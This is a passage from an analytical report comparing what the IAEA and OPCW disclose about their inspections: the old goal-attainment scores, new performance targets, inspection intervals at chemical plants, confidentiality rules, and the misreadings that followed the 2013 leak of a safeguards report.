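The restricted part of the SIR for 2019, for example, describes problems at plants that handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas. Operators of these plants have to measure the material because there are no separate items to count. The IAEA found evidence of bias, poor measurement or poor accounting in 21 of the areas into which it divides such plants. As a result, the material balances showed statistically significant discrepancies, or trends in one direction. The Secretariat added that it had found no indication that anyone had diverted declared material.

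That may well be right, because a badly calibrated instrument can produce the same discrepancy year after year. But faulty measurements also make it harder to notice a real loss. A member state reading this passage can't tell whether inspectors could still detect the loss of one significant quantity in those 21 areas. The old grades would have shown at how many plants of this type the inspectors had completed the checks they considered necessary, although that would not have settled the question.

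The missed verification in Ukraine, which the Secretariat mentioned in a footnote for 2019, is another case. It concerned a research reactor and a related installation at a university in Sevastopol, in Crimea. The IAEA had reported a missed verification there for 2015 in almost the same words. Under the older system, this would probably have counted as a missed goal and prompted an analysis of the reason, but neither footnote includes such an analysis.

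### Did the new method make a score impossible?

The best defence of the change is that the IAEA no longer worked in the way the old score measured. It had explained the new method to its Board in the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), three years before Heinonen's talk.

Under the Safeguards Criteria, inspectors made broadly the same checks at every facility of a given type. Under the newer "state-level" approach, the Secretariat looks at a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, sets technical objectives for that state, and then chooses checks to meet them. The Secretariat wrote that inspectors could concentrate on attaining their objectives instead of "mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities", and avoid doing more than effective safeguards require.

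This is a good reason to drop the old score. If the Secretariat decides that a check adds nothing in a particular state, inspectors shouldn't lose marks for skipping it. The old goals also covered only declared material at known facilities, the weakness Iraq had exposed. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA now also aims to detect undeclared production at declared facilities and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. A score based on the old criteria would ignore much of that work.

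That is a poor reason to report no score. The IAEA had already graded its work under the new method. The main group in its tables for 2010 consisted of states under integrated safeguards, and inspectors met their objectives at 323 of the 352 facilities evaluated in that group. Heinonen also said that the IAEA's guidelines for integrated safeguards still required inspectors to meet minimum quantity and timeliness goals for each facility and for the state. If so, the Secretariat had results it could have reported.

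The change of method didn't reach every state, either. In 2015 the IAEA used state-level approaches in only 54 states with comprehensive agreements. Elsewhere its inspectors still followed the Safeguards Criteria, so the old grades would still have applied. Those other states had 144 facilities, including 11 of the 16 enrichment plants in Heinonen's tables. The Secretariat might have worried that grading only some states would look unfair, but it could have reported one combined figure for all the states where inspectors still followed the Criteria.

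By 2019 the argument from incomplete coverage was much weaker. The IAEA had developed state-level approaches for 131 states, which held 97% of the safeguarded material in states with comprehensive agreements. It was also developing "performance targets", partly to evaluate how effective its safeguards were. It tested the new procedures internally for seven states that year and was still analysing the results when the year ended.

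### The new performance targets

The IAEA completed this project in 2023 and described the outcome in a public report, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Staff begin by working out the paths by which a state could acquire material for a weapon. For example, a state might divert declared uranium and then enrich it at a secret plant.

They then estimate how long the state would need to complete each path. To make these estimates consistent, experts from member states helped the IAEA define a model secret facility with standard processing times. The IAEA calls a path near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if between two and five, and long term if five or more.

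Staff set a coverage goal for each path, with higher detection goals for paths that are short or use the most sensitive material or processes. They then set performance targets for detecting the individual steps, and choose which checks to make, how often and how intensively. By mid-2025 the IAEA had used this procedure for 45 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. It reported that the results were consistent, well documented and reproducible.

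A common procedure of this kind makes it much easier to compare results between states. For a whole group of states, the Secretariat could report the share of performance targets that inspectors met, or the share of near-term paths that they covered to the required standard. The public account of the method includes neither figure.

Readers would also need to know how demanding the targets were. When setting them, the Secretariat considers which effective measures are available and how efficiently it can use them. It also had to keep the new approaches within the department's existing resources. These constraints are sensible, but they mean a target could be low because detection is difficult or expensive. Inspectors could then meet every target and still have only a modest chance of detecting some kinds of violation. The same would apply to any inspectorate that sets its own targets, including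 one for AI.

Publishing the targets for each state would let a government that wanted to cheat look for the path with the weakest coverage. Totals for large groups of states would reveal much less. The Secretariat could also describe the failures without naming the places, as it did in 2000.

### Internal reviews

The IAEA evaluates its own effectiveness. According to its 2025 account, reviewers check at the beginning of the year whether the inspection plan for each state is sufficient to achieve the objectives. Afterwards, they check whether inspectors carried out the plan successfully and dealt properly with any problems. Committees with members from several departments regularly review the evaluations of states, and each year special teams also peer-review a selection of them.

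This is close to what Heinonen wanted member states to see, but the results go to senior managers inside the safeguards department. The head of that department also appoints the peer-review teams. Internal review can improve the work, because colleagues know where to look and may speak more freely in private. But it gives outsiders little evidence, because the people who plan and carry out the inspections also control what others learn about them.

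The restricted SIR for 2019 was no more informative about the findings of the effectiveness reviews and gave only activity figures. The IAEA told the Board that staff had reviewed 21 annual plans that year and that teams had peer-reviewed the evaluations of five of the 183 states it evaluated. It did not say how many plans had fallen short or whether any peer review had led the Secretariat to reconsider a conclusion.

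The section on quality management has the same limitation. In 2019 the department carried out four internal audits and opened 89 "condition reports", which record quality, safety and security events. It closed 80 of the 149 open reports. A large number of new reports could mean that more went wrong or that staff became more willing to report problems. The totals also combine laboratory safety with the quality of inspections.

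The IAEA gives precise performance figures for its equipment. In its public report for the year to June 2025, it stated that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other field systems had been available more than 99.9% of the time, calculated as one minus the number of failures divided by the number of uses. In the same paragraph, it said these systems had contributed significantly to attaining safeguards objectives, but it did not report how many objectives it had attained. The availability figure also does not measure whether the cameras covered the right places or whether anyone followed up on what they recorded.

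### The figures that the IAEA publicises

The worldwide totals for 2025 that Xinhua reported from the IAEA's symposium video in November 2026 don't show how many verifications the IAEA had planned, how many it had to cancel, or how many of the seals had signs of tampering.

Comparing the number of field activities from year to year doesn't show much about how well inspectors perform. The leaked Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015 lists 2,805 such activities, made up of 2,118 inspections, 623 checks of facility design and 64 visits under additional protocols. The IAEA publicly reported more than 3,000 for 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The figure for 2025 was nearly 3,000, a slight drop if the IAEA counted activities the same way.

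A lower total number of verifications could result from better planning or from lost access. When the IAEA applied its new targets, it found that almost all of the states concerned needed no more field activities than before. But the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities also took place in 2025. Only a figure for objectives met could help a reader tell the two causes apart.

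## What does the OPCW report to its members, and what does it publish?

The OPCW describes its inspections in three yearly documents. Member governments receive the classified Verification Implementation Report (VIR), and the public can read the Verification Summary and the OPCW's annual report. An outsider can work out from the public documents how often inspectors visit chemical plants and how often they find something to follow up, but not which countries had problems at their plants, what the problems were or whether anyone fixed them.

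| Document | Readers | How the OPCW issues it | Example of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification Implementation Report | Member states | The Secretariat circulates it and the Executive Council notes it | Report for 2023: circulated 2 August 2024, noted that October |
| Verification Summary | Public | The Director-General issues it directly | Summary for 2018: 23 September 2019 |
| Annual report | Public | The Council considers a draft, then the Conference of the States Parties (the yearly meeting of all members) approves the final text | Report for 2024: draft July 2025, final text 27 November 2025 |

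The public sometimes sees the annual report before the Conference approves it. In 2020 and 2021, according to the OPCW, the Council asked the Secretariat to post the July draft online with a note that the Conference had not yet approved it. The OPCW also publishes a note on how the Secretariat carried out its work programme. *Programme Performance for the Year 2021* (2022), for example, has one chapter on verification and another on inspections.

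### The classified report

The OPCW's three levels of classification are, in rising order, Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. The VIR appears to have the highest. The OPCW's *Report of the 107th Session of the Executive Council* (2024) lists the VIR for 2023 as EC-107/HP/DG.1, and "HP" almost certainly stands for Highly Protected. The Secretariat also puts "HP" in the numbers of its detailed reports on Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. In July 2019 it gave the Council one of these reports and a separate "unclassified summary" without those letters in its number (OPCW, 2019).

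Most of what member states send to the Secretariat has a lower classification. According to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019), states sent 8,926 pages of declarations and other verification documents that year. About 61% of the pages were Protected, 12% Highly Protected, 4% Restricted and 23% unclassified. The Secretariat encouraged states to classify as little as possible, but the classified share of pages had risen from 73% to 77% in a year. If a report must have the same classification as its most sensitive item, a few Highly Protected facts could make the whole VIR Highly Protected.

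The public documents reveal little about what the VIR contains, but the Conference did require one item. In 2009 it approved guidelines on mixtures with low concentrations of certain toxic chemicals, and told the Secretariat to report in the VIR on how many states had implemented them. According to the Summary for 2018, 61 of the 193 member states had replied to at least one of eight yearly surveys, and 43 of those had implemented the guidelines. The VIR may name the other 18, but that is a guess.

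An outsider can't tell from the OPCW's public documents whether the VIR names the states where inspectors found problems, describes the problems, or reports how the states settled them. It is also unclear whether governments receive a better measure of the inspectors' performance than the public does. Outsiders learned such details about the IAEA's Safeguards Implementation Report from leaked copies.

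### How governments discuss the VIR

We know more about the procedure. The Secretariat circulated the VIR for 2019 on 11 May 2020. By 25 June it had collected governments' comments in a separate note, and the Council's chair had summarized informal consultations in writing. The Secretariat issued an addendum to the report on 29 June. In July the Council put off considering the report until its next session. The Secretariat then issued a supplement, a second addendum and a further note on comments, and the Council noted all these documents in October.

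So governments had about five months to ask questions, and the Secretariat gave them more information during that time. The supplements are an old practice. A leaked cable from the US delegation, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, describes a Council session that noted a supplement to the VIR for 2003. The US delegate thanked the Secretariat for improving the VIR reporting process and promised further comments.

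The formal Council session can be very brief by comparison. When the Council noted the VIR for 2023, only Iran and Russia made statements on it, and the public record doesn't include what they said. Other governments could have raised their questions in informal consultations, so their silence need not mean they had no interest. Russia attended as an observer, which suggests that states without a seat on the Council also receive the VIR.

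Governments have had to wait longer for some recent editions. The Secretariat circulated the VIR for 2019 in May 2020, the VIR for 2020 in late June 2021, and the VIR for 2023 in August 2024.

### Why the OPCW issued a public summary

The Director-General's covering note to the Summary for 2018 traces the document to a 2008 conference where member states reviewed how the Convention was working. They reaffirmed the importance of factual reporting on verification results "in the interests of transparency and continued assurance of States Parties' compliance". Before the next review conference in 2013, the Secretariat told them that recent changes had made its reporting more transparent and that it would keep improving it.

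The words that the Director-General quotes from 2008 don't call for a public document, since better reports to governments would also have increased transparency between states. The Director-General justifies publication on the grounds that the Summary is "consistent" with the OPCW's media and public affairs policy. That is a much weaker basis than an order from member states to publish a summary every year.

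### What a reader can work out

The Summary for 2018 is about 30 pages long and full of numbers. The OPCW carried out 299 inspections that year, not counting the work in Syria and Iraq. Fifty-eight concerned chemical weapons and 241 were at industrial sites.

The Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons agents and closely related chemicals with few peaceful uses, while many Schedule 3 chemicals are ordinary industrial products. By far the largest group of plants makes organic chemicals that are in none of the schedules. The OPCW calls these plants "other chemical production facilities".

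The Summary doesn't state the average time between inspections of a plant, but a reader can estimate it by dividing the number of sites by the number inspected in a year. In 2018 inspectors visited 169 of the 4,234 other chemical production sites, or 4%, which works out to one visit per site every 25 years on average. The table also includes 2024, with figures from the OPCW's annual report for that year.

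| Type of site | Inspected in 2018 | Average interval | Inspected in 2024 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 of 27 | 2.5 years | 11 of 28 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 42 of 189 | 4.5 years | 42 of 229 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 19 of 401 | 21 years | 10 of 374 | 37 years |
| Other chemical production | 169 of 4,234 | 25 years | 137 of 4,441 | 32 years |

The numbers of sites for 2018 are identical to those in the Summary for 2017, so the Secretariat may have carried them over by mistake. Another table in the 2018 edition lists 4,264 other chemical production sites, which still gives an interval of 25 years. The same table lists 357 Schedule 3 sites, for which the interval would be 19 years.

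A plant can go longer than the average of 25 years without a visit. From 1997 to the end of 2018, inspectors made 2,144 visits to 1,895 different sites in this group. Some of those sites may have closed, so at least 2,339 of the 4,234 sites, or 55%, had never had an inspection of this kind.

The OPCW's equivalent total at the end of 2017 was 1,760 sites. The difference between the two totals shows that 135 of the 169 visits in 2018 were to sites new to the inspectors, and 34 were to sites they had already inspected. A random draw from the whole list would have produced up to about 70 repeat visits. The Secretariat therefore seems to favour plants it hasn't seen, which fits its explanation in the 2024 annual report that it selects previously inspected sites less often. Some repeat visits are still useful, because a plant's owner would otherwise know after one inspection that no more were coming.

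The Summary also shows at which types of plant inspectors found problems. In 2018 they recorded an "issue requiring further attention" in 13 of the 241 industrial inspections. Nine of these were at the 42 Schedule 2 sites (21%), three were at the 169 other chemical production sites (less than 2%), and one was at a Schedule 1 site.

If those 169 sites were typical, inspecting all 4,234 would turn up issues at about 75. Because the estimate rests on only three cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to more than 200. Inspectors also marked observations for "further information" at 180 inspections. The observations were typically problems with a state's declaration that the Secretariat didn't consider serious enough to count as issues.

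The trade figures reflect less well on the system. When one country sells a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to another, both declare the quantity, and the Secretariat compares the two figures. For trade in 2017, they differed by more than the permitted amount in 546 of the 829 transfers large enough to count, or 66%. For trade in 2023, the share was 70%. Some mismatches have innocent causes, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January. But with so many mismatches, a diverted shipment would be hard to notice.

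A reader can check some of the Secretariat's arithmetic. One table in the Summary for 2018 gives the number of inspections as 321, which is the total for 2017, although the entries add up to 299. The Summary also gives both 42 and 43 as the number of states that received industrial inspections.

### What the Summary leaves out

The Summary for 2018 doesn't name the states or plants behind the 13 issues or describe any of the issues. An issue could presumably be anything from a badly wrong declaration to a chemical that should not have been there. Inspectors had also recorded issues at 23 industrial inspections in 2017, but the Summary for 2018 doesn't give the number that states had since resolved.

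The Secretariat keeps states with unresolved issues at chemical plants anonymous in the Summary, but it names states for other reasons. It names Tonga as the only member that had not submitted its initial declaration, which was due in July 2003. It also lists Azerbaijan, Georgia, Pakistan, Russia and Vietnam as countries that had not agreed to let inspectors combine two inspections in one trip, an arrangement that saved more than €432,000 in travel costs in 2018.

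The Secretariat publishes much more about Syria. According to the annual report for 2024, the Secretariat had raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration since 2014 and considered only seven resolved. It was still concerned about the other 19 because they involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had not verified. The annual report even quotes one of the "HP" reports to the Council, in which the Director-General concluded that Syria's declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete.

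Syria is an exceptional case because it had declared a weapons programme and the Council discussed it at every session. But the Secretariat could publish a similar count of open and closed issues for all chemical plants together, without naming any state or company. The public could then at least see whether the number of open issues was growing.

### "A State Party"

In the Summary for 2018, the Secretariat lists seven states that had declared chemical weapons stockpiles. It names six of them (Albania, India, Libya, Russia, Syria and the United States) but calls the seventh only "A State Party". According to a footnote, this state had asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information. Arms control specialists widely believe it is South Korea.

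The public still learns the result of verification in this state. According to the Summary for 2017, the unnamed country had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. The OPCW also includes the country's weapons in the published world total of about 72,300 tonnes. But journalists and researchers who don't know which country it is can't look for independent evidence that the destruction took place, or ask local people whether it was safe, so they have to rely on the OPCW.

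The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, but the annual report for 2024 still has the same footnote, and the Secretariat still withholds the unnamed state's identity at its request. Any risk that disclosure poses to that state's security is presumably smaller now that the weapons are gone.

The OPCW can also publish more because a state asks it to. In 2024 Ukraine asked it to investigate an incident near the front line. Two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in a grenade and soil samples that Ukraine had collected. Ukraine then asked the Secretariat to publish the full report, and it did.

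### Does a perfect score mean anything?

The Secretariat reported that it met all its inspection aims in both 2017 and 2018, but it didn't explain in either Summary what those aims were. Under the Convention's verification annex, inspectors at an ordinary chemical plant must check that its activities match the state's declaration and, in particular, that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals are present.

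The score does suggest that inspectors got into every site they visited and could do enough of their work there to satisfy the Secretariat. If a state had blocked an inspection badly enough, the Secretariat would presumably have had to report a lower figure, and governments would have asked why.

A score for meeting the aims doesn't show how often inspectors would miss a chemical that someone had tried to hide, though. In 2018 they took and analysed samples during nine of the 241 industrial inspections, including only two of the 169 at other chemical production sites. At the remaining 167, they must have relied on other methods, such as looking around the plant and reading its records, which may have been good enough.

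The perfect score apparently also includes five visits to plants that turned out not to be subject to inspection. Errors in declarations can put such plants on the list, so the inspectors may not have been at fault. Still, it is unclear what full success means at a plant that shouldn't have been inspected. The score also leaves out Tonga, where the Secretariat could not carry out its verification tasks without an initial declaration.

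A score that is 100% every year can't show whether the inspectors are getting better or worse. The IAEA's old goal attainment figures were more useful partly because they included failures that governments could ask about. The Secretariat would need to explain what counts as a failed inspection to make the OPCW's score informative, so that readers could judge how hard it is to fail.

The OPCW has a much better measure for its laboratories. It runs regular proficiency tests for institutions that want to analyse its samples. One laboratory usually prepares the samples, another evaluates the answers, and each participant gets a grade. In one test that finished in 2018, nine of the 16 participants received an A, three a B and three a C, and one failed. In the next test, two of the nine participants failed.

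A laboratory that does badly on these tests can lose its right to receive OPCW samples until it performs well again. The Summary for 2018 marks one laboratory, the Chemical, Biological and Radiological Defence Research Institute in South Korea, as suspended. The public could therefore read how laboratories performed, including that some failed and which one was suspended, but for the inspectors who collect the samples it could read only the perfect score.

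### Has public reporting grown or shrunk?

The Summaries for 2017 and 2018 were both issued in late September and are almost the same in structure and content. Later editions may exist, but the 2018 Summary is the newest that is easy to find. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue, *OPCW institutional documents*, lists 25 documents from mid-September to early November 2026, and none is a Verification Summary.

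This is weak evidence that the series has ended. The catalogue's compilers warn that it is incomplete and that new documents may be added late. The Summaries also belonged to a numbered series of notes, and the catalogue has a gap in that series at S/2567/2026, between 21 September and 14 October. The missing note could be a Summary or something else.

If the Summary has ended, the annual report is the obvious place to look instead. The edition for 2024 still gives the number of industrial inspections, the number of sites of each type and the mismatches in trade. Inspectors recorded issues at 11 of 200 industrial inspections, or 5.5%, almost exactly the rate in 2018. At 108 inspections, they recommended that the state provide more information in its declarations. The Secretariat also reported no "uncertainties", apparently a more serious category than issues.

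The industry section, however, gives less detail than the Summary. It doesn't break down the 11 issues by type of plant, so readers can no longer see whether Schedule 2 sites still cause most of them. It also omits the running total of sites ever inspected, which let readers work out that more than half of the largest group had never been inspected. The score for meeting inspection aims is missing too, but that matters less.

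The OPCW no longer publishes the regional breakdown either. In 2018, Asia had 58% of inspectable industrial sites but received only 42% of inspections, while Latin America and the Caribbean had 5% of the sites and received 11% of the inspections. The difference might reflect the mix of plants in each region or an effort to spread visits among countries. Without later figures, the public can't tell whether the pattern has continued.

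The annual report clearly shows a fall in industrial inspections. The OPCW carried out 241 every year from 2014 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. The Secretariat kept inspections for the most dangerous chemicals, those in Schedules 1 and 2, at their 2018 levels and made the whole reduction at the other two types of site. As a result, the average interval between inspections at other chemical production sites rose from 25 to 32 years.

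The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported a return to 241 industrial inspections a year. If the OPCW divided them as it did in 2018, the average interval between inspections at other chemical production sites would fall to about 26 years. It would remain above the earlier 25 years because the number of these sites has grown.

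## Why are the full reports restricted, and what happened when some leaked?

The IAEA and the OPCW keep their full reports from the public mainly because they have promised states to protect what inspectors learn. That promise justifies withholding some details about countries and companies, but it is a poor reason to withhold information about how well the inspectors performed. Several complete Safeguards Implementation Reports (SIRs) have leaked since 2013. The June 2013 leak led to misleading comparisons between Iran and other countries, but the analysts who wrote about the leaks reported no stolen trade secrets, no attacks on sites and no state that stopped cooperating as a result.

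### The legal rules

The model for NPT safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 5, the IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. It may not pass on anything it obtains through the agreement to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions:

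- It may give the Board specific information about a state, and may give it to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the IAEA's responsibilities require.
- It may publish summarised information on the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to do so and the states directly concerned agree.

This ban is very broad because it applies whether or not disclosure would hurt anyone. But it covers information that the IAEA *obtained* by carrying out an agreement, whereas the Secretariat itself calculates what share of its own goals the IAEA met. One could argue that a score for a single country still reveals what inspectors found there. That argument is much harder to make for a total across dozens of countries, and the IAEA already publishes many such totals for its activities.

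The IAEA also seems to read paragraph 5 fairly loosely. The exception for specific information mentions the Board, but member states without a seat on the Board receive the SIR too. The exception for publication covers only summaries about nuclear material, yet the public Background includes criticism of Iran for rejecting experienced inspectors. So the Board apparently has some freedom to publish more. But member states haven't asked for a general loosening. In a 2024 resolution, the IAEA's General Conference stressed the importance of fully observing confidentiality for all information about safeguards.

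The OPCW's confidentiality rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention itself, in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. A state can make information about itself confidential by designating it so, without having to show that disclosure would be likely to cause damage. The Director-General can also treat information as confidential, but only after judging that its disclosure "could reasonably be expected to cause damage" to the state or to the system for implementing the Convention.

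The OPCW may publish general information in line with decisions of the Conference or the Executive Council, and may publish anything about a state with that state's express consent. It must also routinely give member governments the data they need to be assured that others are complying, including "general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification activities". Governments could therefore cite the Convention if they want a more informative measure than the Secretariat's perfect score for meeting its inspection aims. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 has no similar requirement.

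The OPCW's rules on leaks are also stricter than the IAEA's. Paragraph 5 binds only the IAEA, while the Convention requires every government to protect what it receives from the OPCW according to its classification. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If someone breaks the rules, the Director-General must investigate, can discipline staff and, in serious cases, can waive their immunity from prosecution. The OPCW's member states added a detailed Policy on Confidentiality in May 1997, the month after the Convention entered into force. These stricter rules may be one reason full Verification Implementation Reports (VIRs) apparently haven't appeared online, while full SIRs have.

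### Trade secrets and site security

Inspectors see things that a company's competitors would like to know, such as the layout of an enrichment plant or the quantities a chemical plant produces. Most of this information never appears in an annual report. When a state considers design information particularly sensitive, INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to examine it on the state's premises, so it doesn't have to be sent to Vienna. OPCW inspectors may include only facts relevant to compliance in their reports, and, as far as effective verification allows, the Secretariat must store information in a form that doesn't identify the plant.

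In the SIR, trade secrets are mainly a reason to restrict the state-by-state tables. If a country has only one enrichment plant, a figure for the country is also a figure for the company that runs the plant. The IAEA could deal with this by combining the figures for several countries.

Protecting trade secrets doesn't require withholding the number of states that refused access, or information about the IAEA's staff and training. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015), which leaked, devotes 17 pages to effectiveness and efficiency. Much of that part covers the IAEA's own planning, equipment, laboratory work and quality management, so a company would learn little about its competitors from it.

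Site security is a separate concern, because a thief or attacker would want to know where dangerous material is and how much there is. This also applies mostly to the state tables, not to late paperwork, missed inspection goals or spending. The IAEA already publishes a list of facilities under safeguards, so the extra risk comes from figures that show how much material is in a country with only one or two sites. For the OPCW, security was a stronger reason for secrecy while states still had declared stockpiles waiting for destruction.

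### Would publication help a state to cheat?

A government planning a violation would like to know where inspectors rarely go and what they have trouble measuring. This is a reason to keep confidential the performance targets for each state, the tables of inspection effort, and any passage that describes a particular weakness. Such weaknesses can last for years, as the missed verifications in Sevastopol show, so delaying publication wouldn't always solve the problem.

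But the governments that might cheat already receive the SIR, so keeping it from the public hides very little from them. (North Korea, which left the IAEA in 1994, is an exception.) Secrecy is more useful against companies, smugglers or terrorists acting without their government's knowledge. Such actors matter more for chemical weapons, which a fairly small plant can produce, than for a state's nuclear weapon programme.

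The risk of helping people evade inspections is also a weak reason to restrict totals. A smuggler who learned that inspectors had met their goals at 90% of enrichment plants worldwide still wouldn't know which plants were in the other 10%.

Publicising a weakness that still exists can also help to fix it. The IAEA did this with the outdated small quantities protocol, and its announcement may have encouraged some states to replace theirs.

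### Would states cooperate less?

Inspectors depend on cooperation that they can't easily force. Under INFCIRC/153, a state has to consent to the inspectors the IAEA proposes to send. Additional protocols are voluntary. If the IAEA broke its promise of confidentiality, a government could become less helpful without openly violating its agreement, for example by taking longer to answer questions and volunteering nothing.

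Governments face a related problem with intelligence. A government may know about another state's secret nuclear site from a spy or an intercepted message, but keep quiet because revealing it could expose the source. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that an international organisation can help by receiving the intelligence, acting on it and keeping it from wider circulation. They collected data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

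This study is the best evidence that secrecy can improve verification, but it applies to only a small part of an annual report. Publishing the full report could expose a source if, for example, the Secretariat explained exactly why it had not yet drawn the broader conclusion for a particular state. There is no such risk in publishing the number of inspections the IAEA missed. The study also concerns governments that supply information about other countries, and an inspected state might react differently to publicity about itself.

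The SIR apparently contains little about intelligence in any case. *The 2013 IAEA Director General's Safeguards Implementation Report* (2014), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, criticized the leaked report for 2013 for lacking any meaningful discussion of how the IAEA receives, authenticates and uses information from national intelligence agencies. The IAEA could describe its general procedures without identifying any source. Without that description, even member states had little in the report by which to judge whether the IAEA handled intelligence properly.

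Secret intelligence can help inspectors, but it can also damage trust. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements but risky for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors. Carnegie and Carson add that intelligence sharing gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence. In the interview *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), former IAEA official Tariq Rauf says that states supplying intelligence often insist on anonymity. In his view, the IAEA can't independently verify such information. It can use intelligence as a reason to ask questions but needs other evidence before taking further action. He thinks this arrangement helped to politicise the process.

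### Can publicity weaken the rules?

Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicity about violations sometimes encourages more of them, even though it usually seems helpful because it can shame violators and reassure other states that they would hear about any cheating. Under what they call the "pessimism mechanism", a state learns that many others are breaking a rule and concludes that breaking it would do little harm to its own reputation. Under the "threat mechanism", a state learns that a rival is acquiring a dangerous weapon and starts its own programme in response.

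They set this out in a formal model with three states. State A decides whether to break the rule. An enforcer, such as the United States, can see what A did, but state B can't. The enforcer also knows whether it can punish A severely enough that A will probably stop. It then decides whether to reveal the violation. If it does, A can start complying again or accept the punishment, and B decides whether to break the rule too. The enforcer has most reason to stay silent when it probably can't change A's behaviour and B would respond to the news by breaking the rule.

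Carnegie and Carson compared the model's predictions with declassified American documents. They found that US leaders concealed other countries' nuclear violations when they thought the progress was irreversible and would lead more states to break the rules. Otherwise, the leaders shared information to reassure other governments and organise punishment. Carnegie and Carson also warn that frequent concealment can undermine confidence in enforcement.

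This research gives little reason to keep the SIR from the public. In the model, the danger comes from telling other governments, and member governments already receive the SIR. To avoid the pessimism mechanism, the Secretariat would have to withhold bad news from them too, which would make the report much less useful. Public anger could still push a government to react to a threat it already knew about. But most of the SIR concerns missing forms, limited access and the inspectors' own work, and it describes few violations that would frighten a neighbour.

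The more ordinary political worry is that people will use the figures unfairly. This is mainly a reason to restrict tables that let readers rank countries by cost, inspection effort or number of late reports, and only a weak reason to restrict technical sections. The events of June 2013 tested this worry.

### The leak of June 2013

The SIR for 2012 was among the papers for the Board meeting that began on 3 June 2013. Hibbs recounts that someone leaked it to news agency reporters in Vienna within a day. Bloomberg published a story on 5 June, and two days later Reuters' *Iran not UN nuclear watchdog's only headache, report shows* (2013) reported that Iran was not the only country stalling inspectors' requests for information.

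Both stories focused on the 71 states with late answers. On Twitter, people not only mistook late answers for refusals but also drew comparisons with Iran. The tweets that Hibbs collected included several other mistakes:

- One gave 45% as the share of IAEA members that were "delinquent". The writer had apparently divided 71 by the IAEA's 159 members. The IAEA applied safeguards in many non-member states too, and 71 is only about 39% of the 180 states with safeguards in 2014.
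- Another claimed that 159 member countries had consistently responded late, which seems to confuse the total membership with the 71.
- A third compared 1,356 calendar days of IAEA work in Iran with 180 in France. But in France, a nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA inspects only selected facilities. In Iran it had to cover all declared nuclear material and also verify compliance with Security Council resolutions.

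The main dispute with Iran was about possible undeclared material and activities. Some people also said that Iran had filed all its required reports on time, but even if that was true, a state can accurately report its declared material while hiding something else.

Ditz went further in an Antiwar.com article, *IAEA: Nearly Half of Members Not Cooperating With Demands*, writing that roughly half of the IAEA's members were "in the exact same boat as Iran" in refusing to cooperate sufficiently to clarify or resolve the IAEA's questions. Goldschmidt's quotations from the SIR show that the Secretariat had used those words about cooperation for "several" states. The 71 states had only failed to answer in time, but the article applied the much more serious complaint to all of them.

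On 9 June, two days after the Reuters story, Hibbs published his correction that nearly all the frequently late states were developing countries with few nuclear activities. None had an advanced nuclear fuel cycle. Uruguay and Monaco had missed many deadlines, but very few readers would have thought Monaco posed the same problem as Iran. Brazil, China, Denmark, Greece, Ireland, Mexico, Poland and Portugal had missed some deadlines.

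Hibbs regretted telling Reuters that states "are always trying to see what they can get away with". His remark added to the confusion even though he is a specialist, so it isn't surprising that people on Twitter added to it too.

This is evidence that people will misuse a leaked report, although the figure that caused the most trouble was a total that named no states. States are usually kept anonymous to prevent political misuse, but in this case anonymity made misuse easier. A list of the 71 states and the reasons for their delays would have let readers see that most had little in common with Iran. Ditz even complained that the states' identities were secret.

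### Goldschmidt's case for naming states

Goldschmidt concluded from the same leak that the IAEA should identify the countries that were obstructing inspectors, while Hibbs wanted it to help those that were struggling with their paperwork.

Late or missing declarations under additional protocols were too common to show which states were troublemakers. In 2012, 22 states with such a protocol submitted no declarations, 24 more did not submit some that were due, and another 53 submitted some late. That is 99 states in total, compared with the 117 that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol at the end of 2013.

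Goldschmidt thought the debate neglected states that had significant nuclear activities but no additional protocol. Four of these states had sent accounting reports more than 40 days late. The table's last column gives the total number of reports implied by the other figures.

| State | Reports more than 40 days late | Share of reports due | Implied total due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | More than 180 | 18% | About 1,000 |
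| Egypt | 20 | 4% | About 500 |
| Thailand | 16 | 81% | About 20 |
| Syria | 2 | 100% | 2 |

(One of the figures for Thailand must be slightly wrong, because 16 is not 81% of any whole number of reports. Thirteen late reports out of 16 would fit.)

Brazil looks worst by number of late reports and Syria by percentage, although Syria had only two reports to send. We can't tell from either ranking which country was most likely to be hiding something. A public table like this would probably have led to more bad comparisons unless the Secretariat explained why the reports were late and whether the delays had affected its checks.

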